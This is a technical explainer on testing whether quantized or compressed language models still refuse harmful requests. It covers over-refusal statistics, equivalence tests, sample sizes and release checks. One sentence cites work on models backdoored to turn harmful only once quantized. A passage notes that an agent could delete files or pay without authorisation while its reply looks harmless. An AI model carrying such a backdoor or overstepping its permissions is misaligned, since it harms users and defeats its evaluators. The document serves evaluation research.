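Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless ones, then

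$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. If it only becomes more cautious, $H$ and $F$ rise together and $d'$ stays about the same.

Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B fits the second description. Its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 10.3 percentage points lower than the original's, but its refusals of 210 harmless requests written in the same style rose from 20 (9.5%) to 32 (15.2%). If every reply that did not comply counts as a refusal, $d'$ goes from 1.44 to 1.42. This calculation is rough because Kaya's rule for partial answers differs between harmful and harmless requests. The 5.7-point rise in refusals is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 10.0, and Kaya had not planned the comparison in advance.

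Someone who cares only about harmful help could still call this build safer, since it gives less of it. But it is safer only in the way that any more cautious model is, and it also refuses more harmless requests. The usual check, the safe prompts in XSTest, would have missed this, because the build's refusals on those plain questions changed by only 0.4 points.

In other models, over-refusal changed a great deal while refusals of harmful requests hardly moved. The first four rows of this table are the models in which Abbas and colleagues found a significant change in over-refusal at 4 bits, and the last three come from Xu and colleagues' tests of compressed caches:

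| Model and change | Refusals of harmful requests, AdvBench (points) | Refusals of safe requests, XSTest (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4-bit weights | +1.0 | +22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 4-bit weights | −0.4 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit weights | −0.8 | −15.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M, 4-bit weights | −9.8 | −7.2 |
| Yi-1.5-34B, 3-bit cache | −0.4 | +10.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 3-bit cache | −0.8 | +10.4 |
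| Yi-1.5-9B, 2-bit cache | −75.0 | +83.2 |

In five of the seven rows, the refusal rate on harmful requests moved by a point or less. Averaging over models also hides changes in over-refusal. The average refusal rate on safe requests across Abbas and colleagues' eight models went from 18.6% to 19.1%, because increases in some models and decreases in others nearly cancelled out.

AdvBench partly explains the mismatch. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of AdvBench prompts at 16 bits, so a more cautious build could not have scored noticeably higher. A less cautious build would start by answering borderline requests, and AdvBench seems to contain almost none for this model. The 15-point fall in over-refusal could therefore mean that the 4-bit build recognises safe requests better, or that it is more likely to answer any request. XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, which resemble the safe ones, could help show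 which. Abbas and colleagues collected and judged the replies to those prompts but did not analyse the results.

Yi-1.5-9B with a 2-bit cache is the extreme case. It refused 85.2% of the safe prompts, up from 2.0% with the original cache. It had originally refused 153 of the 200 unsafe prompts, but it stopped refusing 84 of them. Even if it started refusing all 47 that it had not refused before, it refused only 116 unsafe prompts, or 58%. It therefore refused safe prompts more often than unsafe ones, and its $d'$ fell from about 2.8 to below zero. This failure would have been hard to miss, because the ordinary refusal rate also fell sharply. The model's perplexity rose from 5.3 to 225 as well, so WildGuard may have labelled some garbled replies as refusals.

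### Fewer refusals without more harm

A build that refuses fewer harmful requests doesn't necessarily give more harmful help. With a 2-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B lost 85.5% of its AdvBench refusals, but its perplexity rose from 6.86 to 94,349, which is equivalent to picking each token at random from a list of 94,349. A model in that state is very unlikely to have given usable instructions. Milder cases also occur, such as the replies in Abbas and colleagues' study that were neither refusals nor harmful.

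For someone who uses the refusal rate as an alarm, a false alarm like this only takes up the time needed to read some replies. It is less serious than missing a loss of safety, which would then reach users.

### Stereotypes in longer answers

Refusal tests consist mostly of short exchanges about obviously harmful requests, so they leave out much of what people want from a safe model. Ferrara's study tests one of the things they leave out, using two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, at several levels of rounding. It also includes Bonsai-27B, which Prism ML made by retraining the Qwen model to work with 1-bit weights.

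In the main test, each model had to continue 160 articles that open with a stereotype. A *rebuttal* is an answer that challenges the stereotype, corrects it or declines to go on. At 16 bits, Qwen gave a rebuttal in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma in 63.4%. In every build with at least 4.0 bits per weight, the share of rebuttals stayed within 5 percentage points of the original model's. In every build with 2.8 bits or fewer, it fell by 25 to 54 points.

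Refusals of harmful requests were a poor guide to these losses:

| Build | Refusals of harmful requests | Rebuttals (points) | Endorsements of the stereotype (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 2.79 bits | Still at least 98% | −24.8 | −0.1 |
| Bonsai-27B, 1.13 bits | 98.8% | −28.4 | +20.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B, 2.22 bits | Down 5.7 points | −27.6 | +16.9 |

The first build had largely stopped working rather than become biased. About a quarter of its answers only repeated the opening of the article. It could apparently still write refusals even though it could no longer reliably continue a text.

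Bonsai-27B is more worrying because it wrote fluently and endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its answers, up from 7.7% for the Qwen original. It explicitly declined to continue only 2.9% of the time, down from 26.1% for the original. So a model can keep refusing requests for dangerous help while almost ceasing to decline a different kind of request. Prism ML's retraining, rather than the low precision itself, may have caused this.

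The short tests did better as a group, flagging every build that lost many rebuttals in answers that went beyond repeating the prompt. Bonsai's accuracy on a multiple-choice bias test, for example, fell by 7.7 points, so an evaluator who ran that test along with the refusal tests would have noticed a problem. The short tests did not show what the problem was, because none of them measures rebuttals.

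The size of these effects depends on which model judges the answers. Gemma's endorsements rose by 16.9 points according to the main judge's labels, but by only 5.0 points according to those of a second judge, Google's Gemini. Both judges also labeled too many answers as rebuttals. In a sample of 80 answers, weighted to represent the full set, the main judge labeled 76% as rebuttals, while a human annotator labeled 47%. This overcounting affects the comparison between builds only if the judge's errors changed with the level of compression, and 80 answers are too few to rule that out.

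Ferrara's earlier article, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (August 2026), argued more broadly that compressed models pass short safety checks but produce unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of their open-ended answers. But that share was between 24% and 27% across the compression levels tested, so compression seems to have had little effect on it. A refusal test misses this bias, but if the original model is equally biased, the test has not missed a difference between the builds.

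The current version of the paper supports the narrower conclusion that the risk lies in very low precision. Its two "3-bit" builds store 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, so their names overstate how much they have been compressed, whereas the article claimed that such names understate it.

### Truthfulness and actions

Refusal rates don't predict truthfulness well either. Abbas and colleagues used HaluEval, in which a model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one. Rounding to 4 bits changed accuracy significantly in six of their eight models, raising it in three and lowering it in three. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 5.4 points of accuracy while its refusal rate fell by 0.8 points. SmolLM2-1.7B gained 9.7 points of accuracy even though its refusal rate fell by 18.5 points. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, none of the eight models' scores changed significantly.

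Models this small are hard to test for truthfulness, so these numbers are weak evidence of real changes. The gain for SmolLM2-1.7B comes from scoring each answer by the probability the model assigns it. When Abbas and colleagues had the model choose between the two answers, labelled A and B, the same rounding lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points. HaluEval always lists the correct answer first, so if rounding makes a model more or less biased towards "A", the model will seem more or less truthful.

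A larger omission is what a model does as an agent, when it can run code, send messages or spend money. An agent can write a harmless final reply after doing something harmful, such as deleting files or making an unauthorised payment. Kadadekar, Kaya, Xu and colleagues, and Abbas and colleagues all scored written text, so their results give little indication of whether a compressed agent would stay within its permissions, even if it still refused every request on AdvBench.

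### Grading what the reply contains

OpenAI has moved away from refusal as the aim of safety training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge remotely. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered the prompt phrased as an engineering problem but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. On a refusal test that contained only the second prompt, o3 would have scored perfectly, even though anyone could get the same information by rephrasing the request.

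The difficulty is greatest for dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A general answer to a question about biology or computer security may be harmless when a detailed one isn't, so a model that must either comply fully or refuse has no good option.

In the newer method, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a *safe completion*, which gives general information without the dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how safe the reply is, $s$, and another how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

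$$r = h \cdot s$$

In an invented example, a detailed and dangerous answer might get $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A one-line apology might get $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give answers like it. Partial violations lower $s$ without bringing it to 0, so a serious violation reduces the reward more than a slight one.

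Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise identical models, one on safe completions and one to refuse. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. On a separate sample of prompts about illegal activities, human reviewers rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse.

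The failures also became less severe. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of the unsafe replies from GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may account for only part of the gap.

Comparing builds by refusal rate can mislead because a refusal judge must label a safe overview as either a refusal or an answer. Suppose the original model answers a dual-use question in general terms, and a 4-bit build adds working quantities and temperatures. A judge that counts both replies as answers will record no change. If the 4-bit build instead replaces the overview with an apology, the same judge will record an added refusal, although neither reply was dangerous. Determining which build is riskier requires comparing the detail in the two replies.

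Other developers and researchers have made similar changes. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring replies that follow policy and are more helpful to the user. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites a growing body of work on replies that explain the problem and offer safer alternatives. Its method changes only how the model writes the reply, not whether it refuses.

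### What OpenAI now reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document describing the model's safety tests, uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure for harmful requests. This is the share of cases in which neither the model's reply nor its actions break OpenAI's policies, so both refusals and harmless partial answers count as safe. OpenAI's main measure for the earlier GPT-5.6, "not_unsafe", was also based on the output, not on whether the model had refused.

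The Astra card also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. A model can easily improve on either by giving up some of the other, so improvement on both is better evidence than a rise in one rate. Separate tests for agents grade the model's actions as well as its final reply.

OpenAI still reports refusals where almost any help would be harmful. In its test of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For attacks that adapt over several turns, OpenAI scores whether a reply could help someone do harm, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

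Two warnings in the card also apply to compressed builds. OpenAI expected earlier GPT models to score lower on the fixed jailbreak prompts because its attackers had designed those prompts to defeat them. Similarly, if an evaluator picks only prompts that the original model refused, a changed build cannot score better than the original. OpenAI also introduced harder tests after its models came close to the maximum score on its standard ones. Many of the models in the compression studies are similarly close to the maximum score on AdvBench.

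### When the refusal rate is good enough

The refusal rate measures safety best on requests to which any real answer would be harmful, such as direct requests for instructions to make a weapon, because refusing is then nearly the same as being safe. It becomes less informative as more of the requests have a safe partial answer. For a model trained on safe completions, the evaluator also needs to grade the content of the answers.

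The prompts must also leave room for the refusal rate to change. If the original model refuses nearly all of them, the refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones will often be more sensitive to a change in caution. If the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests both stay the same, a general shift towards refusing or answering is much less likely. If both rise or both fall, the build has probably become more or less cautious. If they move in opposite directions, its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart has changed.

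Refusal rates are comparable only if both builds write coherent text, since a build may refuse less often only because it can no longer write coherently. The judge's errors must also be about the same for both builds.

Finally, the test has to resemble the use that the evaluator is worried about. Kaya's 4-bit builds show that this matters even when choosing between refusal tests. The forced openings revealed a change in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama-3.2-3B. The jailbreak prompts revealed a change in Llama-3.2-3B, but Qwen2.5-3B's compliance with them fell by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. An evaluator who ran only one of the two tests would have concluded that one of the models had not changed.

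## What would show that two builds are equivalent in refusal?

Checking whether two builds refuse alike requires specifying what has to match and how closely. Different standards need different tests and very different numbers of prompts.

### Five standards, from strictest to loosest

| What has to match | What a match guarantees | Changes that can meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, word for word | The same greedy reply to every tested prompt, so no judge has to label anything | Reruns on a fixed set-up, batch-invariant kernels |
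| Output distributions | Nearly the same chance of each possible reply when the build samples | Strict speculative decoding, very mild quantization |
| Decision on each prompt | The same requests refused, though the wording may differ | Some restarts and small serving changes, if few prompts are borderline |
| Rate within each harm category | No category much worse than before, though single decisions may change | Probably many 8-bit builds, but few studies have tested enough prompts per category |
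| Overall rate | Only that the total is about the same | Many 8-bit builds and some 4-bit ones |

Two builds with exactly the same output distribution would also give the same greedy replies, so matching distributions is a looser standard than matching greedy replies only because researchers accept a close match. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a build "distribution-lossless" if its output distribution is practically indistinguishable from the original's. Its looser term, "task-lossless", means that benchmark accuracy stays within sampling variance. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares the probabilities that the original and quantized models give to every possible next token at the point where they choose an answer.

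Two builds that give nearly the same distribution over whole replies to a prompt must refuse it at nearly the same rate. If the total variation between those distributions is 0.02, the chances of refusal differ by at most 2 percentage points, however the judge defines a refusal. But researchers usually report total variation per token, and small differences can add up over a reply. With a value of 0.001 at each of 200 tokens, the chances of refusal could differ by almost 20 percentage points in the worst case.

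Requiring two builds to make the same decision on every prompt is often too strict, even when the change between them should have no effect. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. Rerunning it, switching its engine, or changing the number or type of GPUs switched 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers between right and wrong. They conclude that this share, called churn, has no natural value to test against. An FP8 build of the model had 8.7% churn with no loss of accuracy, while an FP8 cache had 9.0% churn and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so churn alone would not have distinguished the harmless change from the harmful one.

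In practice, then, most claims about quantized builds have to rest on rates.

### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

Suppose a build loses five refusals and gains one on 100 prompts. Its refusal rate has fallen by 4 points. McNemar's test asks how often a fair coin would split those six changes at least this unevenly. With $L$ lost and $G$ gained refusals, the one-sided probability is

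$$p = \sum_{k=L}^{L+G} \binom{L+G}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{L+G}$$

Here the probability is 7/64, or 11%, and counting uneven splits in both directions doubles it to 22%. By the usual 5% limit, the difference is not significant. This doesn't show that the builds are equivalent, because too few prompts changed to distinguish a real fall in refusals from chance. An evaluator who used ten prompts would almost never find a significant difference.

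With enough prompts, even trivial differences become statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that its own experiment had more than 11,000 paired trials, so an effect far too small to matter would have been significant. Kübler and colleagues found a statistically significant accuracy loss of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an FP8 cache.

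Many published comparisons show neither that two builds are equivalent nor that they differ. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals on capability tests. Among those from one company's recent releases, 17% showed equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference (a few showed both), and 78% showed neither. Many of these comparisons are small because they cover a single subject of a larger test.

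Singh also examined 16 claims by researchers and companies that a compressed model was as good as its original. None of the researchers or companies had stated a tolerance in advance, but Singh estimated that 10 of the 11 evaluations reported in sufficient detail had enough questions for a 2-point tolerance.

In Kadadekar's study of batching across 15 models, the average share of safety labels that changed differed by only 0.28 points between types of safety training, well inside a 3-point tolerance. Because the study covered so few models, Kadadekar avoids claiming equivalence and reports only "no detectable association".

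### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the builds differ by at least the tolerance $t$, and the data have to rule that out. If $\Delta$ is the true shift, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge t \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < t$$

The standard procedure, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Schuirmann and Westlake, uses two tests. One checks whether the data rule out a fall in the refusal rate of $t$ or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a rise of $t$ or more. The builds pass if the data rule out both at the 5% level.

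The same result comes from checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between $-t$ and $+t$. The interval is a 90% one because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. For two builds tested on the same $n$ prompts, it is approximately

$$\hat\Delta \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\text{churn} - \hat\Delta^2}{n}}$$

Kaya set a tolerance of 5 points. When Llama-3.2-3B's replies had a forced compliant opening, the language-model judge found no net shift in harmful replies at 4 bits, with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points. The build passed because that interval lies within the tolerance. The human labels gave almost the same estimate, +0.7 points, but their interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, so the build did not pass on that evidence. The human labels are consistent with no difference between the builds, but also with one larger than the tolerance.

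A difference test and an equivalence test can give all four combinations of answers. This table applies the interval formula to counts from Xu and colleagues' compressed caches and from Kaya's 4-bit builds:

| Comparison | Newly answered | No longer answered | Shift in answers, with 90% interval (points) | Significant difference? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4-bit cache, HarmBench | 19 | 22 | −0.9 (−4.2 to +2.4) | No | Yes |
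| Mixtral-8x7B, 3-bit cache, HarmBench | 40 | 35 | +1.6 (−2.9 to +6.0) | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit weights, ordinary harmful requests | 17 | 2 | +2.7 (+1.4 to +3.9) | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights, jailbreaks | 13 | 54 | −10.3 (−13.5 to −7.0) | Yes | No |

Mixtral's 3-bit cache is the clearest example of the usual error, which is treating "no significant difference" as evidence of equivalence. An evaluator who did this would have accepted the cache, although the data are consistent with a rise of 6 points in harmful answers.

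### Testing only for a loss

An evaluator who worries only about lost refusals can run just one of the two tests, which is usually called a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one.

Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, derived a version for paired yes-or-no data. In terms of refusals, the test statistic is

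$$Z = \frac{G - L + nt}{\sqrt{n\,\big(2\hat q - t(1+t)\big)}}$$

where $\hat q$ is the estimated share of prompts with a lost refusal if the refusal rate had really fallen by exactly $t$. The build passes at the 5% level if $Z$ exceeds 1.645. If the tolerance is zero, the formula becomes $(G-L)/\sqrt{G+L}$, which is McNemar's test.

With a tolerance of 5 points, Mixtral's 4-bit cache gives $Z = 2.81$ and passes. The 3-bit cache gives 1.26 and fails.

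Tango's version is particularly useful for models that refuse nearly everything on a list, because they can lose refusals but have almost none to gain. In simulations with 30 patients, a 10-point tolerance and changes in one direction only, a treatment that was exactly 10 points worse should have passed 5% of the time. It passed two older tests 18.7% of the time and Tango's test 4.4% of the time.

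A one-sided test does not detect extra refusals. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build would pass easily on jailbreak prompts because it complied less often. The evaluator therefore also needs a test of over-refusal on harmless requests, with its own tolerance.

### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose there is no true shift, and $d$ is the expected churn. The measured shift then varies around zero with a standard error of $\sqrt{d/n}$. To pass, it must stay at least 1.645 standard errors inside the tolerance at both ends. For that to happen 80% of the time, there must be a further 1.282 standard errors of room on each side, because the 20% of failures divides equally between the two ends. This gives

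$$n \approx (1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\frac{d}{t^2} \approx 8.56\,\frac{d}{t^2}$$

The approximate numbers of prompts are:

| Tolerance (points) | 2% churn | 10% churn | 20% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 | 343 | 685 |
| 3 | 190 | 951 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 1,710 | 8,560 | 17,100 |
| 0.1 | 171,000 | 856,000 | 1.7 million |

Making the tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many prompts. With 10% churn, the 520 prompts in AdvBench are enough for a tolerance of about 4 points. For those same prompts to support a 1-point tolerance, churn would have to be at most about 0.6%, or three prompts with changed outcomes.

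A worked example from UC Davis Health applies the same calculation to a medical trial with different patients in each group. With an 85% success rate and a 10-point tolerance, the trial needs 219 patients per group. The calculation uses $2p(1-p)$ in place of churn, where $p$ is the success rate, which gives 25.5% here. Giving both builds the same prompts reduces the number needed whenever churn is below $2p(1-p)$.

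Singh's tables of required sample sizes are calculated with 6.18 where the formula above uses 8.56. The value 6.18 is correct for a one-sided test, but in a two-sided equivalence test it gives about a 60% chance of passing instead of the stated 80%. At Singh's typical churn of 12% and a 2-point tolerance, the tables give a sample size of 1,855 items, while the formula gives about 2,570.

Both calculations assume that the true refusal rate hasn't changed. If it has fallen by 2 points and the tolerance is 5, only 3 points of margin remain, and with 10% churn the evaluator needs about 690 prompts instead of 343.

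### What no lost refusals can show

The approximations above work badly when very few labels change. If no refusals are lost in $n$ independent trials, the simpler rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about $3/n$ on the loss rate. With 300 prompts, the bound is about 1%, because a build that loses refusals on 1% of prompts would still show no losses in about 5% of such tests ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$).

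Blagojevich and Sunderland report that restarts changed none of 2,400 decisions, but that the true rate of change could still be as high as 0.15%. This limit is slightly above the 0.125% given by the rule of three because they use a two-sided interval. Batch-invariant kernels removed all the label changes in Kadadekar's 55 selected cases, but that result is still consistent with changes in about 5% of similar cases.

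Tango's test requires slightly fewer prompts. If no label changes in either direction, a build passes at a 1-point tolerance with 268 prompts. The rule of three is the safer guide because it comes from an exact probability, while Tango's formula is an approximation.

### Choosing a tolerance

Published tolerances are mostly round numbers. Kaya uses 5 points, and *SafeStart* (2026), a study of models that run with fewer of their specialised sub-networks to save time, uses 3 points for its refusal tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses 2 points and is unusual in giving a reason, which is that 2 points is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. It also repeats the analysis with 1, 3 and 5 points.

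Converting points into requests shows how much a tolerance permits. This table assumes a million harmful requests and an original that refuses 99% of them, so it answers 10,000:

| Largest fall permitted (points) | Extra requests answered | Total answered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

A build could therefore answer six times as many harmful requests as the original and still count as equivalent within 5 points. When Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B wrote its own openings, the original gave harmful replies to 9 of the 562 requests and the 4-bit build to 24. That rise of 2.7 points is within the tolerance.

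*Safety Under Scaffolding* notes that a fixed tolerance means different things at different starting rates. If a model refuses 98% of requests, a 2-point fall doubles the number it answers. If it refuses 70%, the same fall increases that number by only about 7%. For models that refuse nearly everything, a limit on the ratio of the two builds' answer rates would reflect the risk better than a limit in percentage points, although that ratio is hard to estimate precisely from so few answers.

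The tolerance should also depend on the harm. A few extra answers about nerve agents may be less acceptable than a few thousand about song lyrics. For the most serious categories, a one-sided limit makes sense, because an extra refusal there does little harm and shouldn't offset a lost one. A limit of 0.1 points would require about 3,000 prompts with no lost refusals. If 1% of labels changed, split equally between the two directions, the same limit would require about 62,000 prompts.

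Public prompt sets have far fewer prompts than that in any one category. For example, a build that lost no refusals on Larsen's 15 self-harm prompts could still have a loss rate of 18%. For these categories, an evaluator will usually have to state the limit that the data support rather than claim equivalence within a strict limit.

An evaluator has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, or they can pick one that the build passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) discloses that its 3-point tolerance was chosen after the data came in. An evaluator can instead report the smallest tolerance that the build would have passed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. For Kaya's Llama result, that tolerance is 3.0 points with the judge's labels and 10.7 with the human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as bounds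 on the size of an effect, not as declarations of equivalence. Readers can compare these figures with their own tolerances.

### Judge errors can make a test easier to pass

When a judge makes the same errors on both builds, the shrinking effect that Abbas and colleagues describe makes equivalence easier to claim. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are $s$ and $c$, a measured tolerance of $t$ corresponds to a true one of

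$$\frac{t}{s + c - 1}$$

If HarmBench's keyword list has the error rates reported in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, an evaluator who wants the builds' true refusal rates to differ by no more than 5 points would have to allow a difference of only about 2.6 points in the rates measured by keywords.

If the judge's errors differ between the builds, no fixed adjustment works. The evaluator then needs human labels, and the interval has to include the uncertainty in them. Kaya's human-label interval is wide because the labelled set included few prompts where the judge's results showed no difference between the builds. Kaya had planned to label 100 more of these prompts if agreement with the judge was poor, but did not. Labelling them would have been the most direct way to narrow the interval.

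### Repeated replies and related prompts

If a product samples its replies, an evaluator can draw several from each build for every prompt and compare the average refusal rates. With $k$ replies per build, churn in the sample-size formula gives way to

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i - q_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)} + \overline{q_i(1-q_i)}}{k}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two builds' chances of refusing prompt $i$, and the bars are averages over prompts. More replies reduce the second term, which is the randomness within each build, but not the first, which is the real variation between prompts.

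In Kaya's forced-opening test of Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the churn was randomness of this kind. Showing equivalence within 5 points would take about 660 prompts with one reply each, or about 73 with ten replies each. The total number of replies is similar, but 73 prompts cover far fewer kinds of request.

An analysis that treats ten replies to one prompt, or several rewordings of one request, as independent will produce an interval that is too narrow. Kaya's SORRY-Bench results therefore come from resampling the 120 underlying questions, each with all its rewordings.

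### Testing several categories

If a build must pass in every category, no correction for multiple tests is needed. A build that exceeds the tolerance in one category has at most about a 5% chance of passing that category's test, however many others it passes. However, good builds fail more often under this rule. If each of 12 independent tests has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged build, the chance of passing all 12 is only 7%. Raising the chance of passing all 12 to 80% requires nearly twice as many prompts in each category, with about 16 replacing 8.56 in the formula.

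Anyone who tests many builds and reports whichever ones pass needs to correct for multiple comparisons. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, correcting for four model sizes gave p-values of 0.051 for two of them, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Kübler and colleagues propose three tests for detecting a loss in any category. The first pools all the changes, the second uses only the category with the most significant fall, and the third, Fisher's method, combines the p-values from every category. The pooled test can miss losses in one category when gains in another balance them. In the earlier invented example of weapons and lyrics requests, it detects no loss, but the test of the worst category gives a p-value of about 0.002. None of the three can establish equivalence, because failing to detect a loss is not evidence that there is none.

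### Subtracting the noise floor

An evaluator can subtract the noise floor from churn to estimate how many decisions a change affected beyond the usual variation. Blagojevich and Sunderland do this on the same prompts and find that, in their 9-billion-weight model, NVFP4 weights produce 5.0 points more churn than the noisiest restart (95% interval, 4.0 to 6.0).

The floor, meaning the churn between two runs of the original model, is itself an estimate, so any excess over it needs a confidence interval. Kaya found 3.0 points more churn between sampled replies from Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit build than between two runs of the original, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +6.8. This result doesn't show that quantization changed more decisions than a rerun would, but it also doesn't rule out an excess of more than 5 points.

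Subtracting a typical amount of noise from every fall in the refusal rate would hide real losses, because noise can move the rate up as well as down. Averaging several runs of each build reduces the noise without hiding losses. *SafeStart* compared repeated runs of seven original models with the prompts in a different order, and across 84 comparisons the rate of harmful replies moved by up to 2.75 points. With noise that large, one run of each build is a poor way to check a 3-point tolerance.

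### Test prompts are not real traffic

Benchmark prompts are not a random sample of the requests that matter, though all these calculations treat them as one. Researchers write or select the prompts, often to cover many topics or to defeat particular models. Kadadekar states that the batching results are not estimates of harm in deployed traffic. The figures per million requests above would hold only if real harmful requests resembled the test prompts.

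Whether two builds appear equivalent can depend on the mix of requests alone. In the invented example, refusals fell by 10 points on weapons requests and rose by 2.5 points on lyrics requests. The test contained four times as many lyrics requests as weapons requests, so the overall refusal rate did not change. If real users sent equal numbers of each, it would fall by 3.75 points. Blagojevich and Sunderland found a smaller effect in real data, where giving every task equal weight made the share of changed decisions 1.26 to 1.36 times as large. Reweighting the categories can correct for a known mix, but not for kinds of request that the test leaves out.

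An equivalence result also applies only to the build the evaluator tested. Singh made GPTQ and AWQ builds of four models with five samples of calibration text. On two capability tests, changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight cases. A pass for one GPTQ build therefore doesn't establish that another GPTQ build of the same model would pass.

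## What should be checked before a changed build is released, and can lost refusals be restored?

Before anyone uses a chat model, a developer may train and test it, another organisation may quantize its weights and upload the result, and a hosting company may choose the inference engine, batch size and cache format. Each can change which requests the model refuses, so one organisation's tests do not cover changes the next one makes.

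### Who tests the build that people use?

Some developers publish quantized versions of their own models and test them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these results for the 16-bit Beam model and its two smaller official versions:

| Version | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| FP8 | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| NVFP4 | 88.5% | 82.1% |

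Beam's developer concludes that quantization "maintains safety without sacrificing helpfulness". Reporting both rates makes the claim stronger than refusals alone would.

However, the figures show only that the overall rates are similar. The 16-bit and NVFP4 versions could still give different results on up to 22.6% of the harmful requests, and the table doesn't break the results down by kind of harm. The developer notes that sampling alone can move some capability scores by 1 to 2 points. If refusal rates vary as much, a real fall of that size could go unnoticed.

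A host can also combine weights and a cache format that the developer never tried together. In the capability tests, Beam's developer ran the FP8 weights with an FP8 cache and the NVFP4 weights with a 16-bit cache. A company that used the NVFP4 weights with an FP8 cache to save more memory would be serving a different build from either of those.

Third parties who round an open model's weights can compare their copy with the original, because they have both. The comparison takes modest compute. Kadadekar's safety tests of 51 builds took about 35 GPU-hours, or 41 minutes per build, and labelling the replies took another 18 minutes per build. The quality tests took about 40 GPU-hours. Kadadekar ran the four smaller models on a laptop.

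A hosting company is often the only party that can test the final build, since its users can't see the engine or the cache format. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) hold in *Q-realign* that a company that fine-tunes a model and offers it online remains responsible for its harmful outputs. The same reasoning applies to a company that rounds the weights or the cache. The most practical rule is probably for whoever makes the last change to test the result, and for developers to make this easier by publishing the original model's replies or labels for each prompt.

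Such data are scarce. Kadadekar looked for a public release of the actual refusals of several compressed versions of one model on the same prompts, and found none. An outsider who has only summary scores can calculate the shift between two builds but not the churn.

Testing the quantized file also matters for security, because attackers can exploit quantization. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this with models that become harmful only after they are quantized.

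### Comparing a build with its original

Quality tests can't replace a refusal test. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions best, but its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits. Kadadekar therefore recommends running quality and safety tests in parallel, so that nobody skips the safety test because of a good quality score.

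The same medical study found that the 16-bit models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a much wider gap than rounding caused in any one model. The choice of which model to deploy may therefore matter more than the number format.

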